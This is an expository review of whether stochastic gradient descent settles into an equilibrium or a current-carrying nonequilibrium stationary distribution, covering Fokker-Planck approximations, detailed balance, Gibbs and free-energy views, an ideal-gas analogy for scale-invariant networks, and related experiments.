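# Does stochastic gradient descent reach a nonequilibrium stationary distribution, and which thermodynamic laws constrain it?

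## Stationary distributions, equilibrium and currents

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic algorithm for training neural networks. It changes a network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, in small steps that tend to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network does on its training data. Each step uses only a few randomly chosen training examples, so the path is noisy. If the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, stays fixed, the noise usually persists, and the parameters keep moving long after the loss has stopped improving. A microscopic particle held in a trap in still water behaves similarly. Thermodynamics gives the probability of finding the particle at each point, along with laws for its fluctuations. It is less obvious that SGD has a fixed long-run distribution, or that any of those laws apply to it.

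### One training step

Let θ stand for the parameters and L(θ) for the full training loss, the average of the losses on all M training examples. Plain gradient descent moves θ a short way against the gradient ∇L, the vector of slopes of L, with the learning rate η setting how far. Computing ∇L takes a pass through all M examples. SGD instead picks a random subset of m examples, the minibatch, and uses the gradient of their average loss L_B:

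θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L_B(θₜ)

Adding and subtracting the full gradient splits this into a steady part and a random part:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ) + ξₜ, with ξₜ = η[∇L(θₜ) − ∇L_B(θₜ)]

The rewriting is exact. The noise ξₜ averages to zero over all possible minibatches, because a minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average. Half the covariance of ξₜ is the diffusion matrix D, which records how strong the noise is in each direction of parameter space. Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, calculated it for the case where SGD draws each minibatch afresh. In slightly rearranged form their result is

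D(θ) = (η²/2m) × (M − m)/(M − 1) × G(θ)

where G(θ) is the covariance of the gradients of the individual examples. Larger minibatches mean less noise, and at m = M the noise vanishes. The matrix G changes from place to place, since it depends on how much the examples disagree about which way θ should move. It also has a shape: the examples may disagree strongly along one direction and hardly at all along another.

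### The distribution over parameters

A single run of SGD has one value of θ at each step. The probability distribution P(θ, t) describes the values of θ after t steps across many runs that differ in their random choices. A distribution can also be obtained from one very long run, as the fraction of steps it spends in each region. The two distributions agree only if a single run eventually visits every region that the many runs occupy, in the same proportions. They differ if the loss has several basins and runs cannot leave them.

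When SGD draws minibatches independently, the next value of θ depends only on the present value and the new draw, so θ follows a Markov chain. The probability of being at θ after the next step is the sum, over every point θ′, of the probability of being at θ′ now times the probability of stepping from θ′ to θ. A stationary distribution is one that this operation leaves unchanged, even though individual runs keep moving.

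A chain with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, has exactly one stationary distribution. SGD need not have exactly one. Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-Dissipation Relations for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, notes that with the full batch any distribution concentrated at a single local minimum is stationary, so there are at least as many stationary distributions as minima. He expects several separate ones at small learning rates too. He also gives a case with none, in which a classifier trained on cross-entropy loss without a penalty on large weights can keep lowering its loss by growing its weights, so they drift towards infinity. If some θ fits every example perfectly, all the individual gradients are zero there, and a distribution concentrated at that point is stationary and has no fluctuations.

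### Detailed balance and a three-state example

A stationary distribution does not determine how the chain moves between states. For example, a chain could hop between three states, A, B and C, arranged in a ring, under either of two rules.

| Rule | Clockwise hop | Anticlockwise hop | Stay | Long-run share of each state | Net flow per step across each link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1/3 | 0 |
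| Cycling | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1/3 | 0.10 clockwise |

If 3,000 copies of the chain start on the ring with 1,000 in each state, about 450 hop from A to B at each step under the balanced rule, and about 450 hop from B to A. Under the cycling rule, 600 hop from A to B and 300 hop back. State B still holds 1,000 copies afterwards, since it receives 600 from A and 300 from C and keeps 100 of its own. The two rules look the same in a snapshot of the 3,000 copies but not in a film, because playing the film backwards leaves the balanced chain looking the same and makes the cycling chain turn the wrong way.

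The balanced chain satisfies detailed balance, meaning that in the stationary state every transition is as frequent as its reverse. Physicists call this equilibrium. The cycling chain violates detailed balance and has a probability current, a net flow of probability around the ring. A stationary distribution with a nonzero current is a nonequilibrium steady state. Zia and Schmittmann (2007) use a particle on a ring to make the same point in *Probability currents as principal characteristics in the statistical mechanics of non-equilibrium steady states*. They propose that a full description of any steady state needs both the probabilities and the currents.

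The Kolmogorov criterion is a test for detailed balance that does not require the stationary distribution. Detailed balance holds if, for every closed loop, the product of the hopping probabilities is the same in both directions. For the balanced rule both products are 0.45³. For the cycling rule they are 0.216 and 0.027, so a clockwise circuit is eight times as likely as an anticlockwise one. Entropy production, which measures how irreversible a trajectory is, is calculated from the logarithms of ratios like this one.

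### From discrete steps to a diffusion equation

For a real network nobody can solve the equation that carries P from one step to the next. The usual way forward is to replace the jumps of SGD by continuous random motion, described by a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

dθ = −η∇L(θ) dt + √(2D(θ)) dW

Time runs in units of one training step, and W is Brownian motion, whose increments are independent and Gaussian. Advancing this equation by one unit of time, with the slope and the noise strength held at their starting values, gives back the SGD update, except that a Gaussian of the same covariance has taken the place of ξₜ. A cloud of points that moves by this rule has a density that obeys the Fokker-Planck equation:

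∂P/∂t = −∇·J, with J = −ηP∇L − ∇·(DP)

Here J is the probability current, now a vector at every point of parameter space. Its first term is drift, which carries probability downhill on the loss, and its second is diffusion, which for constant D carries probability from high to low density. A distribution is stationary if the divergence of J is zero, so that as much probability enters any small region as leaves it. Equilibrium is stricter and requires J to be zero everywhere. A stationary distribution can therefore have circulating currents, as on the ring. Near a minimum, a single matrix, called the circulation matrix, measures this circulation.

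If the noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point, D is ηT times the identity matrix for some number T. The distribution P = exp(−L/T)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one, then has zero current. The gradient of P is −P∇L/T, so the diffusion term equals +ηP∇L and cancels the drift. This P is the Gibbs distribution, the equilibrium distribution of statistical physics, with the loss as the energy and T as the temperature.

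The cancellation depends on the Einstein relation, which requires the diffusion matrix to be proportional to the matrix that scales the drift. In a warm fluid it holds because the same molecular collisions cause both the friction and the jitter. In SGD the matrix that scales the drift is η times the identity, while D comes from variation in the gradient across training examples, so the two need not be proportional. In linear regression, for instance, Kunin and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, trace uneven noise to uneven spread in the data. Adhikari and colleagues conclude that the Einstein relation fails for SGD in general and that the steady state should therefore be a nonequilibrium one.

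A failed Einstein relation does not always produce a current. Suppose a quadratic loss L has curvatures h₁ and h₂ along two axes, and the noise is independent along the same axes, with strengths D₁ and D₂. Each coordinate then settles into a Gaussian of variance Dᵢ/(ηhᵢ), and the current is zero. But if D₁ ≠ D₂, the two coordinates have different temperatures, and the joint distribution is not the Gibbs distribution for L. A current appears only when the axes of the noise are not aligned with those of the loss, and h₁ ≠ h₂ and D₁ ≠ D₂.

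Leen and Moody (1993), in *Weight Space Probability Densities in Stochastic Learning*, analysed a linear predictor with one weight, trained on noisy targets, in which the noise in the updates depends on the weight. Let v be the distance of the weight from its optimum, r the variance of the inputs and σ² the variance of the target noise. For Gaussian inputs the stationary density is proportional to (1 + 3rv²/σ²) raised to the power −(1 + 1/(3ηr)). Its tails are heavier than a Gaussian's, since the noise grows as the weight moves away from the optimum, and it approaches a Gaussian only when ηr is very small. The stationary current is zero because a diffusion on a line has no loop around which to circulate. Detailed balance therefore holds, even though the density is not the Gibbs distribution. Whether SGD reaches equilibrium and whether it reaches the Gibbs distribution are thus separate questions,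 though they are often conflated in the literature.

### What the approximation assumes

The equations above assume small steps, Gaussian noise and independent minibatches. The small-step assumption has drawn the most criticism. Yaida objects that SGD does not become an SDE in any limit. As η shrinks to zero, the noise per step shrinks in proportion to η, whereas Brownian motion needs it to shrink like √η, so only smooth, noiseless descent remains. Defenders of the SDE avoid the need for a limit by using a different SDE for each value of η and studying how far it deviates from SGD.

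*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-parameter example in which each minibatch loss is Gθ + ½Hθ², where G and H are independent random numbers. G has mean 0 and variance d, and H has mean λ and variance Γ. One step of SGD multiplies the mean square of θ by 1 − 2ηλ + η²(λ² + Γ) and adds η²d. The variance of θ converges to ηd/(2λ − ηλ² − ηΓ), provided the denominator is positive. The standard SDE gives ηd/(2λ − ηΓ), which lacks the ηλ² term.

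With λ, Γ and d all set to 1, the true variance at η = 0.1 is 0.056 and the SDE gives 0.053, which is close enough for most purposes. At η = 0.5, the true variance is 0.50 and the SDE gives 0.33. From η = 1 upwards, the true variance grows without limit as training continues, while the SDE still predicts a steady state until η reaches 2. Wrongly predicting that a stationary distribution exists is a worse error than getting its width wrong by a few per cent, but it happens only when the step size is comparable to the inverse of the curvature.

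The SDE approximation works better on practical networks than these objections might suggest. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which SDEs closely tracked their optimizers on several kinds of image network, though it grants that SDEs can break down at large learning rates. The theory behind this agreement uses weak approximation. As *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) defines it, an SDE approximates SGD to order α if, for any reasonable quantity, the averages under the SDE and under SGD differ by at most a constant times η^α up to a fixed training time T. This guarantee covers only times up to T, whereas a stationary distribution concerns the limit of infinite training time. Moreover, the variance around a minimum is proportional to η, so a first-order guarantee allows an error as large as the variance itself.

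The central limit theorem supports treating the noise as Gaussian, because a minibatch gradient is an average over m examples and averages of many independent terms tend to be Gaussian. This requires m to be large, though still much smaller than M. Adhikari and colleagues checked the assumption in their numerical examples and found it adequate, but whether it holds elsewhere is unsettled. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review reports of heavy-tailed gradient noise, in which very large fluctuations are far more common than under a Gaussian distribution, and describe an ongoing debate over what causes the heavy tails.

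In practice, minibatches are usually not independent. Most training code shuffles the data and goes through all of it once per epoch, so the later minibatches in an epoch depend on the earlier ones. Yaida's derivation assumes independent draws, although he shuffles the data at each epoch in his own experiments. With shuffling, the chain is no longer Markov from step to step. It is Markov again if θ is sampled only once per epoch, but the loss landscape and diffusion matrix are then different.

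### Where the question came from

The Fokker-Planck treatment predates modern deep learning. In 1988 Ritter and Schulten derived a Fokker-Planck equation, valid near a local optimum, for a self-organising map, a network that learns without labelled examples. Radons, Schuster and Werner derived one in 1990 for networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients. Leen and Moody then set out the general theory for ensembles of networks. They stated that the stationary densities are not in general Gibbs distributions and that the conditions for detailed balance usually fail in more than one dimension. They also simulated, on a small logic problem, a variant that uses only the sign of the gradient, and the ensemble spread out from a local minimum and collected at the global one. In the second part of the same work, Orr and Leen (1993) predicted how long networks take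 to hop between basins.

Researchers soon disagreed over the diffusion term. Radons and colleagues used the mean square of the whole update, while Hansen and colleagues used only its variance, which leaves out the square of the average gradient. That square produces the ηλ² term in the one-parameter example above, so the dispute of the early 1990s has in effect come back. Heskes (1994), in *On Fokker-Planck approximations of on-line learning processes*, showed that the two versions agree for small learning rates close to a minimum, where the average gradient is nearly zero.

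Heskes also found that the Fokker-Planck equation can give the wrong escape times from a minimum. The equation comes from expanding the exact equation in powers of the learning rate η and keeping two terms. Far from a minimum, however, the stationary density behaves like exp(−F/η) for some function F, so each derivative of it brings down a factor of 1/η, and the discarded terms are as large as the ones kept. Heskes tested the consequence by simulating each learning rule alongside a second rule with the same average update and noise covariance but Gaussian noise. Both rules have the same Fokker-Planck equation, but they took different times to escape from a minimum, and the gap widened as the learning rate shrank. The equation is therefore reliable for the shape of the distribution around one minimum, but it may not be accurate for how probability is divided among several minima, which depends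 on rare escapes.

There are three views of SGD's long-run behaviour. The first is that minibatch noise acts as a temperature and the parameters settle into equilibrium, as a physical system would. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...* (2025) explores this view for networks whose output stays the same when all their weights grow by the same factor. Chaudhari and Soatto argue in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2017) that SGD reaches a steady state with currents that never stop, and Adhikari and colleagues share this view. Ignashin and colleagues hold that there is no stationary distribution in the nearly flat directions of the loss, because the parameters keep spreading out for as long as training lasts.

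## The equilibrium view: training noise as a temperature

The equilibrium view is attractive because it is simple. If the long-run distribution of SGD were a Gibbs distribution, a single temperature would replace the whole diffusion matrix, and the results of equilibrium thermodynamics would apply directly to training. This happens exactly in one idealised case, and defenders of the view argue that real networks resemble that case closely enough for a thermodynamic description to work.

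### The exact case

The idealised case has isotropic, constant noise: the training examples disagree about the gradient equally in every direction, and by the same amount wherever θ happens to be. The covariance G(θ) is then s² times the identity matrix, where s² is the variance of one example's gradient along any single direction. If the minibatch is a small part of the data, the diffusion matrix becomes η²s²/(2m) times the identity. A Gibbs distribution at temperature T needs a diffusion matrix of ηT times the identity, which gives

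T = ηs²/(2m)

The temperature rises with the learning rate η and falls with the batch size m. For s² = 1, η = 0.1 and m = 100, it is 0.0005, and doubling both η and m leaves it unchanged. The result is exact for the SDE, provided the loss grows fast enough far from the origin for the probabilities to add up to one. For SGD, it holds only when the steps are small.

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, used this case to ask which of two minima, A and B, SGD would favour. Near each minimum the loss is roughly quadratic, so the Gibbs probability of a basin depends on its depth and on its volume. With the temperature above, the odds are

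p_A/p_B = √(det H_B / det H_A) × exp((L_B − L_A)/T)

(Their printed version differs by a constant factor in T from what their SDE implies.) The determinant of the Hessian is the product of the curvatures, so it is small for a wide basin. Suppose minimum A is deeper than minimum B by 0.02 but much narrower, with a determinant 10,000 times as large. At T = 0.002, A is about 220 times as likely as B. At T = 0.01, B is about 14 times as likely as A. Raising T shifts probability from the deeper minimum to the wider one.

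This argument offers a thermodynamic reason for a widely reported pattern: small minibatches and large learning rates lead to wider minima, which often do better on new data. However, the odds apply only after runs have had time to cross between the basins in both directions, which takes exponentially long, and Jastrzębski and colleagues call the assumptions too restrictive for practical networks.

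### The work of 2017

A version of the idea from statistics appeared the same year. Bayesian inference fits a model by finding a probability distribution over its parameters, called the posterior. If L is the average negative log-probability per example over M examples, the posterior is proportional to exp(−ML), which is a Gibbs distribution at T = 1/M. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposed running SGD at a constant learning rate and treating the points it visits as samples from the posterior.

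They assumed Gaussian noise, a noise covariance that stays constant near the minimum, steps small enough for the SDE, and a loss that is quadratic over the region SGD explores. Under these conditions θ follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which also describes a particle on a spring in a fluid. Its stationary distribution is a Gaussian whose covariance Σ solves

HΣ + ΣH = (η/m)G

When G is s² times the identity, the solution is Σ = TH⁻¹, the covariance of the Gibbs distribution for a quadratic loss. Setting the learning rate to η = 2m/(Ms²) makes T equal to 1/M. With M = 50,000 examples, minibatches of m = 100 and s² = 1, that learning rate is 0.004.

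For any other G, the Gaussian generally has the wrong shape. Mandt and colleagues therefore chose the learning rate that brings it closest to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies the mismatch between two distributions. They also considered multiplying the gradient by a matrix and found that the best choice is proportional to G⁻¹, the inverse of the noise covariance. This choice restores the Einstein relation, because the drift then scales with ηG⁻¹ and the diffusion matrix becomes η²G⁻¹/(2m), which is the same matrix up to a constant. Equilibrium in this work therefore depended partly on the user's choice of matrix, and it held only around one minimum.

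Jastrzębski and colleagues tested whether the ratio η/m matters in real networks. If each step advances time by η, the SDE depends on the learning rate and batch size only through that ratio, so runs with equal ratios should give similar curves when plotted against epochs. They trained the image classifier VGG11 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A run at η = 0.001 and m = 128 closely matched one at η = 0.005 and m = 640. When they enlarged the minibatch on VGG11 and ResNet56, raising η in proportion to m reproduced the small-batch curve better than raising it in proportion to √m. In four-layer networks trained on pictures of clothing, higher η/m was associated with smaller Hessian eigenvalues, meaning wider minima.

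This is good evidence for the SDE, but only weak evidence for equilibrium. The scaling argument doesn't depend on the shape of the noise, so two runs with equal η/m should match even if both have strong currents. The preference for wide minima is also ambiguous, because it could come from their larger volume or from the shape of the noise. Gradient noise tends to be strongest along sharply curved directions, and Huang and Deng list this alignment as a separate reason why SGD leaves sharp minima.

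Jastrzębski and colleagues assumed such an alignment in their main derivation, setting the gradient covariance equal to the Hessian. The equation for Σ then gives the same variance, η/(2m), in every direction. The temperature of a direction with curvature h is h times its variance, or ηh/(2m), so stiff directions are hotter than soft ones. The current is zero because the noise and the curvature share their axes, but no single temperature describes the distribution. Luo and Wang (2020) compared the competing formulas numerically in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* They found that relationships based on this special case may not hold outside it, and supported a version in which the Hessian and the gradient covariance enter as separate factors.

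### SGD as free-energy minimisation

A more recent form of the view does not fix the temperature in advance. Let U be the mean loss under a distribution P, and let S be the entropy of P, the average of −ln P, which is large when P spreads over many parameter values. The Helmholtz free energy is F = U − TS. If P* is the Gibbs distribution at temperature T, then ln P* = −L/T − ln Z, and substituting this into F gives

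F(P) = −T ln Z + T × KL(P‖P*)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when P = P* and positive otherwise, so the Gibbs distribution has the lowest free energy of all distributions. A system that minimises F over all distributions is therefore in the Gibbs state.

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) proposed in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* that SGD at a fixed learning rate η minimises the free energy F for some temperature T(η) that rises with η. They trained small, scale-invariant convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps with minibatches of 128. They kept the weights on a sphere of radius one because a drifting weight norm would have changed the effective step size.

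The mean loss U was easy to measure, but an accurate estimate of the entropy S needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of parameters d. The approximation used instead takes N = 1,000 weight vectors from a stretch of the run, joins each to its 50 nearest neighbours, and adds up the lengths of all the links to get a total ℓ. The estimate is S = d ln ℓ − (d − 1) ln N, plus an unknown constant. If the cloud of points doubles in size, ℓ doubles and S rises by d ln 2. If the free energy F = U − TS has its minimum at the state SGD reaches, a small change in learning rate leaves F unchanged to first order at fixed T, so T = dU/dS. The unknown constant doesn't affect T, which depends only on differences in U and S.

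In the smaller, 8-channel network, which could not fit all its training data, loss and entropy both levelled off at values that rose with the learning rate. The fitted temperature also rose steadily. Before fitting, Sadrtdinov and colleagues smoothed the two curves and left out the smallest learning rates, whose runs had not settled, and the largest, at which the weights moved almost at random over the sphere. The larger, 64-channel network, which could fit every training example, behaved the same way for learning rates between about 0.001 and 0.01. At lower rates its loss and entropy kept falling together, and the ratio of their changes, a temperature measured along the run, decayed towards zero.

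They attribute the difference to the gradient noise, which dies out as SGD approaches a minimum that fits every example. The smaller network has no such minimum. At its best point, the individual gradients average to zero but don't vanish, so the noise persists. A physical heat bath keeps its temperature when a particle reaches the bottom of its well, whereas the noise in the larger network disappears there, so the constant-noise assumption fails outright for that network.

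Even the clean result for the smaller network is weaker evidence for equilibrium than it looks. The state at each learning rate needed the lowest free energy only among the states that SGD reached across learning rates, not among all possible distributions. A suitable T exists whenever the curve of U against S bends upwards. The Gaussian steady states of Mandt and colleagues all pass this test, because their equation makes Σ proportional to η for every G. U is then proportional to η, and S equals (d/2) ln η plus a constant, so the slope dU/dS is 2U/d, which rises with η. This holds even when probability circulates around the minimum. The sampling window was also short. Its 1,000 weight vectors show how far the weights move over a brief stretch, and slow spreading along nearly flat directions would barely show up in them.

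### An ideal gas of weights

Pressure and volume make a more demanding test possible. In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...*, several of the same researchers let the weight norm r move freely and added weight decay, which shrinks all the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step. The loss of a scale-invariant network does not change when all the weights grow or shrink together, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the weight vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, a perpendicular step makes the vector longer. Weight decay makes it shorter, and the norm settles where the two effects balance.

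Let v be the variance of the minibatch gradient along any direction tangent to the sphere, measured at r = 1. Under isotropic noise, the direction of the weight vector has a Gibbs distribution on the sphere. The table gives the full correspondence for a network with d weights.

| Gas | Trained network |
|---|---|
| Energy U | Mean training loss |
| Temperature T | ηv/(2r²) |
| Pressure p | Weight decay λ |
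| Volume V | r²/2 |
| Gas constant R | (d − 1)/2 |

Weight decay adds a penalty of λr²/2 to the loss, which is exactly pV. A system at fixed temperature and pressure minimises the Gibbs free energy, U − TS + pV. Spreading the same distribution of directions over a sphere of radius r adds (d − 1) ln r to the entropy, so the r-dependent part of the free energy is λr²/2 − T(d − 1) ln r, which is minimised at r² = T(d − 1)/λ. In the gas variables, this is the ideal gas law, pV = RT. Substituting the formula for T shows that r should grow as the fourth root of η/λ when v is constant.

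The gas law also constrains the entropy. In thermodynamics, Maxwell relations follow from the fact that the second derivatives of a free energy do not depend on the order of differentiation. The one that applies here equates the fall in entropy with pressure, at constant temperature, to the rise in volume with temperature, at constant pressure. In terms of the training settings it becomes

∂S/∂(ln η) − ∂S/∂(ln λ) = (d − 1)/2

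Each derivative is taken with the other setting fixed. Equivalently, multiplying η by c and dividing λ by c should raise the entropy by (d − 1)/2 × ln c. This prediction seems unlikely to hold by accident, because it relates the entropy to η and λ with no adjustable constant.

They first tested the theory on a three-dimensional toy loss with artificial isotropic noise, and the simulation closely matched the exact answers available for that case. They then trained a thin version of ResNet-18, an image network, with d = 43,692 weights for a million steps on CIFAR-10, at many combinations of η and λ. The noise level v changed with the settings, mainly through the product ηλ, so the gas law with a fixed noise strength failed. When they inserted the measured v, the predicted radius agreed with experiment except at large η and λ, where finite steps pushed the weights further out than the SDE predicts.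 They call the radius comparison a sanity check, since it follows from the SDE without any thermodynamics. For the entropy relation, they fitted a smooth surface to the noisy entropy estimates and found that the two sides differed by at most about 3%.

The noise in such a network is not isotropic, so the researchers follow Chaudhari and Soatto in replacing the loss with an unknown potential Φ. The distribution is then exp(−Φ/T₀), where the training settings determine the temperature T₀. Any positive density has this form for some Φ, so the claim is substantive only because they also assume that Φ stays the same as those settings change. They could not directly test whether the network minimises a free energy because Φ is unknown, so their main evidence was the entropy relation.

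### Why the entropy relation holds anyway

In reply, *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (Itin, 2026) showed that the entropy relation follows from a symmetry of the SGD update and would hold whether or not the network was in equilibrium.

One step of SGD with weight decay takes the weights w to

w′ = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L_B(w)

If we multiply the weights by √c, multiply η by c, and divide λ by c, the product ηλ doesn't change. Weight decay therefore shrinks the weights by the same fraction as before, and its part of the step is √c times as long. The gradient is smaller by a factor of √c, because changing the direction of the larger weights by a given amount takes a longer movement. Multiplied by the new learning rate cη, it gives a step √c times as long as before. The starting weights and both parts of the step have all grown by a factor of √c, so the updated weights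 are exactly √c × w′.

For example, with two weights starting at w = (1, 0), a minibatch gradient of (0, 0.5), η = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, one step gives (0.99, −0.05). With c = 4, the weights start at (2, 0), η is 0.4, λ is 0.025 and the gradient halves to (0, 0.25). One step then gives (1.98, −0.10), twice the earlier result.

If the two runs see the same minibatches, the same scaling holds at every later step, so one run remains an enlarged copy of the other, with the same weight direction and the same loss. Scaling all the weights by √c therefore turns a stationary distribution at (η, λ) into one at (cη, λ/c). For a distribution on a sphere of dimension d − 1, this raises the entropy by (d − 1) ln √c = ((d − 1)/2) ln c. Differentiating with respect to ln c gives the Maxwell-type relation.

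The derivation does not use a Gibbs distribution, detailed balance, Gaussian noise or small steps. If the first distribution has a current, the second has an enlarged copy of it, and the relation still holds. Agreement within 3% is therefore no evidence for equilibrium. It does test the entropy estimator, the smoothing, and whether separate runs with corresponding settings reach corresponding stationary states, which the symmetry alone does not guarantee.

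The same argument explains the odd behaviour of the noise level. In terms of z = w/√η, the update becomes z′ = (1 − ηλ)z − ∇L_B(z), where the learning rate η and weight decay λ appear only as the product ηλ. Every quantity that is independent of the length of the weight vector, including the loss and v, therefore depends on η and λ only through ηλ. The varying noise level was a departure from the theory in the gas model, but here it follows from the update.

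Itin also showed that the symmetry holds when the optimizer averages past gradients, and when the network also has an output layer that is not scale-invariant, if that layer's learning rate and weight decay are left unchanged. In a small simulated network with such a layer, the original and rescaled runs matched to within rounding error. For AdamW, a popular optimizer that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, the weights must grow by a factor of c instead of √c, and the right-hand side of the entropy relation doubles to d − 1. This is exact only when AdamW's small stabilising constant is zero.

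The gas model still applies when the noise is isotropic, because isotropic noise does produce equilibrium. Itin uses the ideal gas as a reference from which to calculate corrections, as physicists do for real gases. But the two predictions that held up in networks, for the radius and for the entropy, would also hold in a network far from equilibrium. The radius follows from a balance between gradient steps and weight decay, which doesn't require zero current.

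### Testing training settings against the definition of a temperature

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), published in July by an independent researcher, examines more directly whether anything in ordinary training behaves as a temperature should. It sets its definition in advance, counting a noise source as a temperature if its strength is the same in every direction and does not depend on the network's current state, and in particular does not vanish at minima of the loss. The stationary distribution is then the Gibbs distribution, and the standard theory of escape over barriers applies, in which a warmer system crosses a barrier more easily.

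Dong applied the definition to six candidates: minibatch noise, the learning rate, the batch size, dropout (which switches off randomly chosen units during training), weight decay, and combinations of these after a correction for their effect on training speed. Dong mainly tested them on two-layer transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained with AdamW on minibatches of 64. The networks had to predict a symbol that depends jointly on K earlier symbols, with K between 2 and 4. A network typically performs at chance until the parts of a solution line up, so the waiting time is a natural measure of how easily it crosses a barrier.

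None of the six qualified as a temperature. Raising the learning rate amplifies the noise and also speeds up training, so Dong converted the amplification into an equivalent change of clock speed. After this conversion, there was no net help in crossing the barrier, only a steady worsening that reached a factor of 60. The noise also depended on the state of the network. The power of the minibatch noise differed by a factor of 2.5 between networks that had learned the task and networks still stuck on the plateau, and the power of dropout noise differed by a factor of 72. Dropout damaged solutions with many parts about 2.7 times as much as solutions with few. By contrast, uniform random noise that Dong added to the weights, which meets the definition by construction, shortened the wait for K = 3.

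The failure of minibatch noise was predictable, since the diffusion matrix D changes with θ. The learning-rate result is more informative because it tests whether imperfect noise can still act as a temperature in practice, and in these experiments it did not. The evidence is limited, though, because the networks were small and used AdamW instead of plain SGD, and Dong gives figures for only some of the six settings. The formula Dong fitted to the injected-noise experiments is also in some tension with the conclusion that SGD noise does not act as a temperature, since it adds the injected temperature to an intrinsic SGD noise level of about 0.0005, as if the two were of the same kind.

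The definition is also stricter than equilibrium, because it requires the Gibbs distribution of the training loss itself. Noise that varies from place to place can still leave every current at zero, as in Leen and Moody's one-weight predictor, and such a system would fail Dong's test while satisfying detailed balance. The experiments are evidence against the claim that training noise is a temperature for L, but they do not measure a current.

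### A learning rate is not only a noise level

Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, object to calling the learning rate η a temperature at all. You can heat a fluid without changing the force on a particle in it, but raising the learning rate scales both the drift and the diffusion. It also changes what the algorithm effectively minimises. To first order in η, gradient descent with finite steps follows smooth descent on L + (η/4)|∇L|². With minibatches, the extra term contains the squared minibatch gradient, so it pushes θ towards regions where the updates are small and the noise is weak.

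Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to reverse sequences of 16 symbols, after corrupting 5% of the target symbols. They used Adam, a close relative of AdamW, at one learning rate for 1,000 steps, then raised or lowered the rate by a factor of five. The higher rate gave smaller fluctuations in the updates. In a simple linear model, it gave larger ones, as the temperature picture would suggest. The researchers attribute the difference to the number of available solutions. The linear model has a single minimum, so a higher rate only makes it fluctuate more there, while the transformer can move along many flat directions to a region where the fluctuations are smaller.

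This does not directly contradict Sadrtdinov and colleagues' finding that loss and weight entropy rise with η. They measured the spread of the weights in very long runs of SGD, whereas the transformer experiment tracked the size of updates early in training under a different optimizer. The Gibbs distribution implies that the mean loss rises with T, but it has no general implication for update size when G varies from place to place.

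However, the objection exposes a gap in the evidence. Both the free-energy and the ideal-gas experiments held the batch size m at 128 and varied the learning rate η, so their temperatures reflect both noise strength and step size. Changing m at a fixed η would change the noise but not the average step. For isotropic noise and small steps, the fitted temperature should then be proportional to 1/m.

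## A steady state with circulating currents

A circulating state can have the same distribution over parameters as an equilibrium one, so testing for currents requires tracking how the weights move. Supporters of the nonequilibrium view expect a current because SGD noise is very uneven across directions, and near a minimum they can calculate it from the Hessian and the diffusion matrix. Simulations of small networks agree closely with the calculation. The evidence from larger networks is weaker, partly because several effects attributed to currents also occur without them.

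### Splitting the drift

In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, Chaudhari and Soatto computed the full diffusion matrix D of the minibatch noise for small image classifiers with about 20,000 weights. Nearly all its eigenvalues were close to zero. Its rank was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights, so the noise pushes the weights in a few hundred directions at most. The eigenvalues were almost the same at 20%, 40% and 100% of training, so Chaudhari and Soatto treated D as roughly constant over training but highly uneven across directions.

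To see what distribution this noise produces, write the stationary distribution as P = exp(−Φ), with the temperature absorbed into Φ. The drift of SGD then splits into two parts:

−η∇L = (−D∇Φ + ∇·D) + j

The part in brackets is the drift of an equilibrium process that, with the same noise, would have the same distribution P but no current. The remainder j is the velocity of the circulating flow, which equals the probability current divided by P.

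While the distribution is still changing, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the stationary distribution keeps falling, and j does not contribute to this fall. Chaudhari and Soatto conclude that SGD minimises a free energy in which Φ replaces the training loss L. Φ is proportional to L when the noise is isotropic. The free energy falls for any j, so its fall cannot be used to tell whether a current exists.

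They also assumed that j has zero divergence, so the flow preserves volume in parameter space. It follows that j always points along surfaces of constant probability. From this they concluded that the most likely trajectories are closed loops, which they called limit cycles.

The argument works in two dimensions, where a surface of constant probability around a peak is a closed curve. With thousands of weights, the surface has thousands of dimensions, and a path can move over it without returning to its starting point. The term "limit cycle" is also misleading, because a limit cycle normally attracts nearby paths, which a flow that preserves volume cannot do.

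Chaudhari and Soatto illustrated the idea with a two-dimensional landscape Φ that has wells at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and a saddle between them. They added a rotating force that left the stationary distribution unchanged. When the force was weak, the points where the total force vanishes moved slightly away from the bottoms of the wells. When it was strong, the simulated path circled the saddle. But the noise in this example is isotropic, and gradient descent on a real loss with isotropic noise gives a Gibbs distribution with no current. The drift is therefore not the gradient of any loss, and SGD with that noise could not produce it.

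Their evidence from a real network came from a small classifier trained for 100,000 epochs on handwritten digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. They saved the weights after every epoch, discarded the first 1,000 epochs, and took the Fourier transform of the changes between epochs. Independent random steps would have equal power at all frequencies, but the transform had extra power at low frequencies. The weights also stayed correlated with their earlier values over very long lags.

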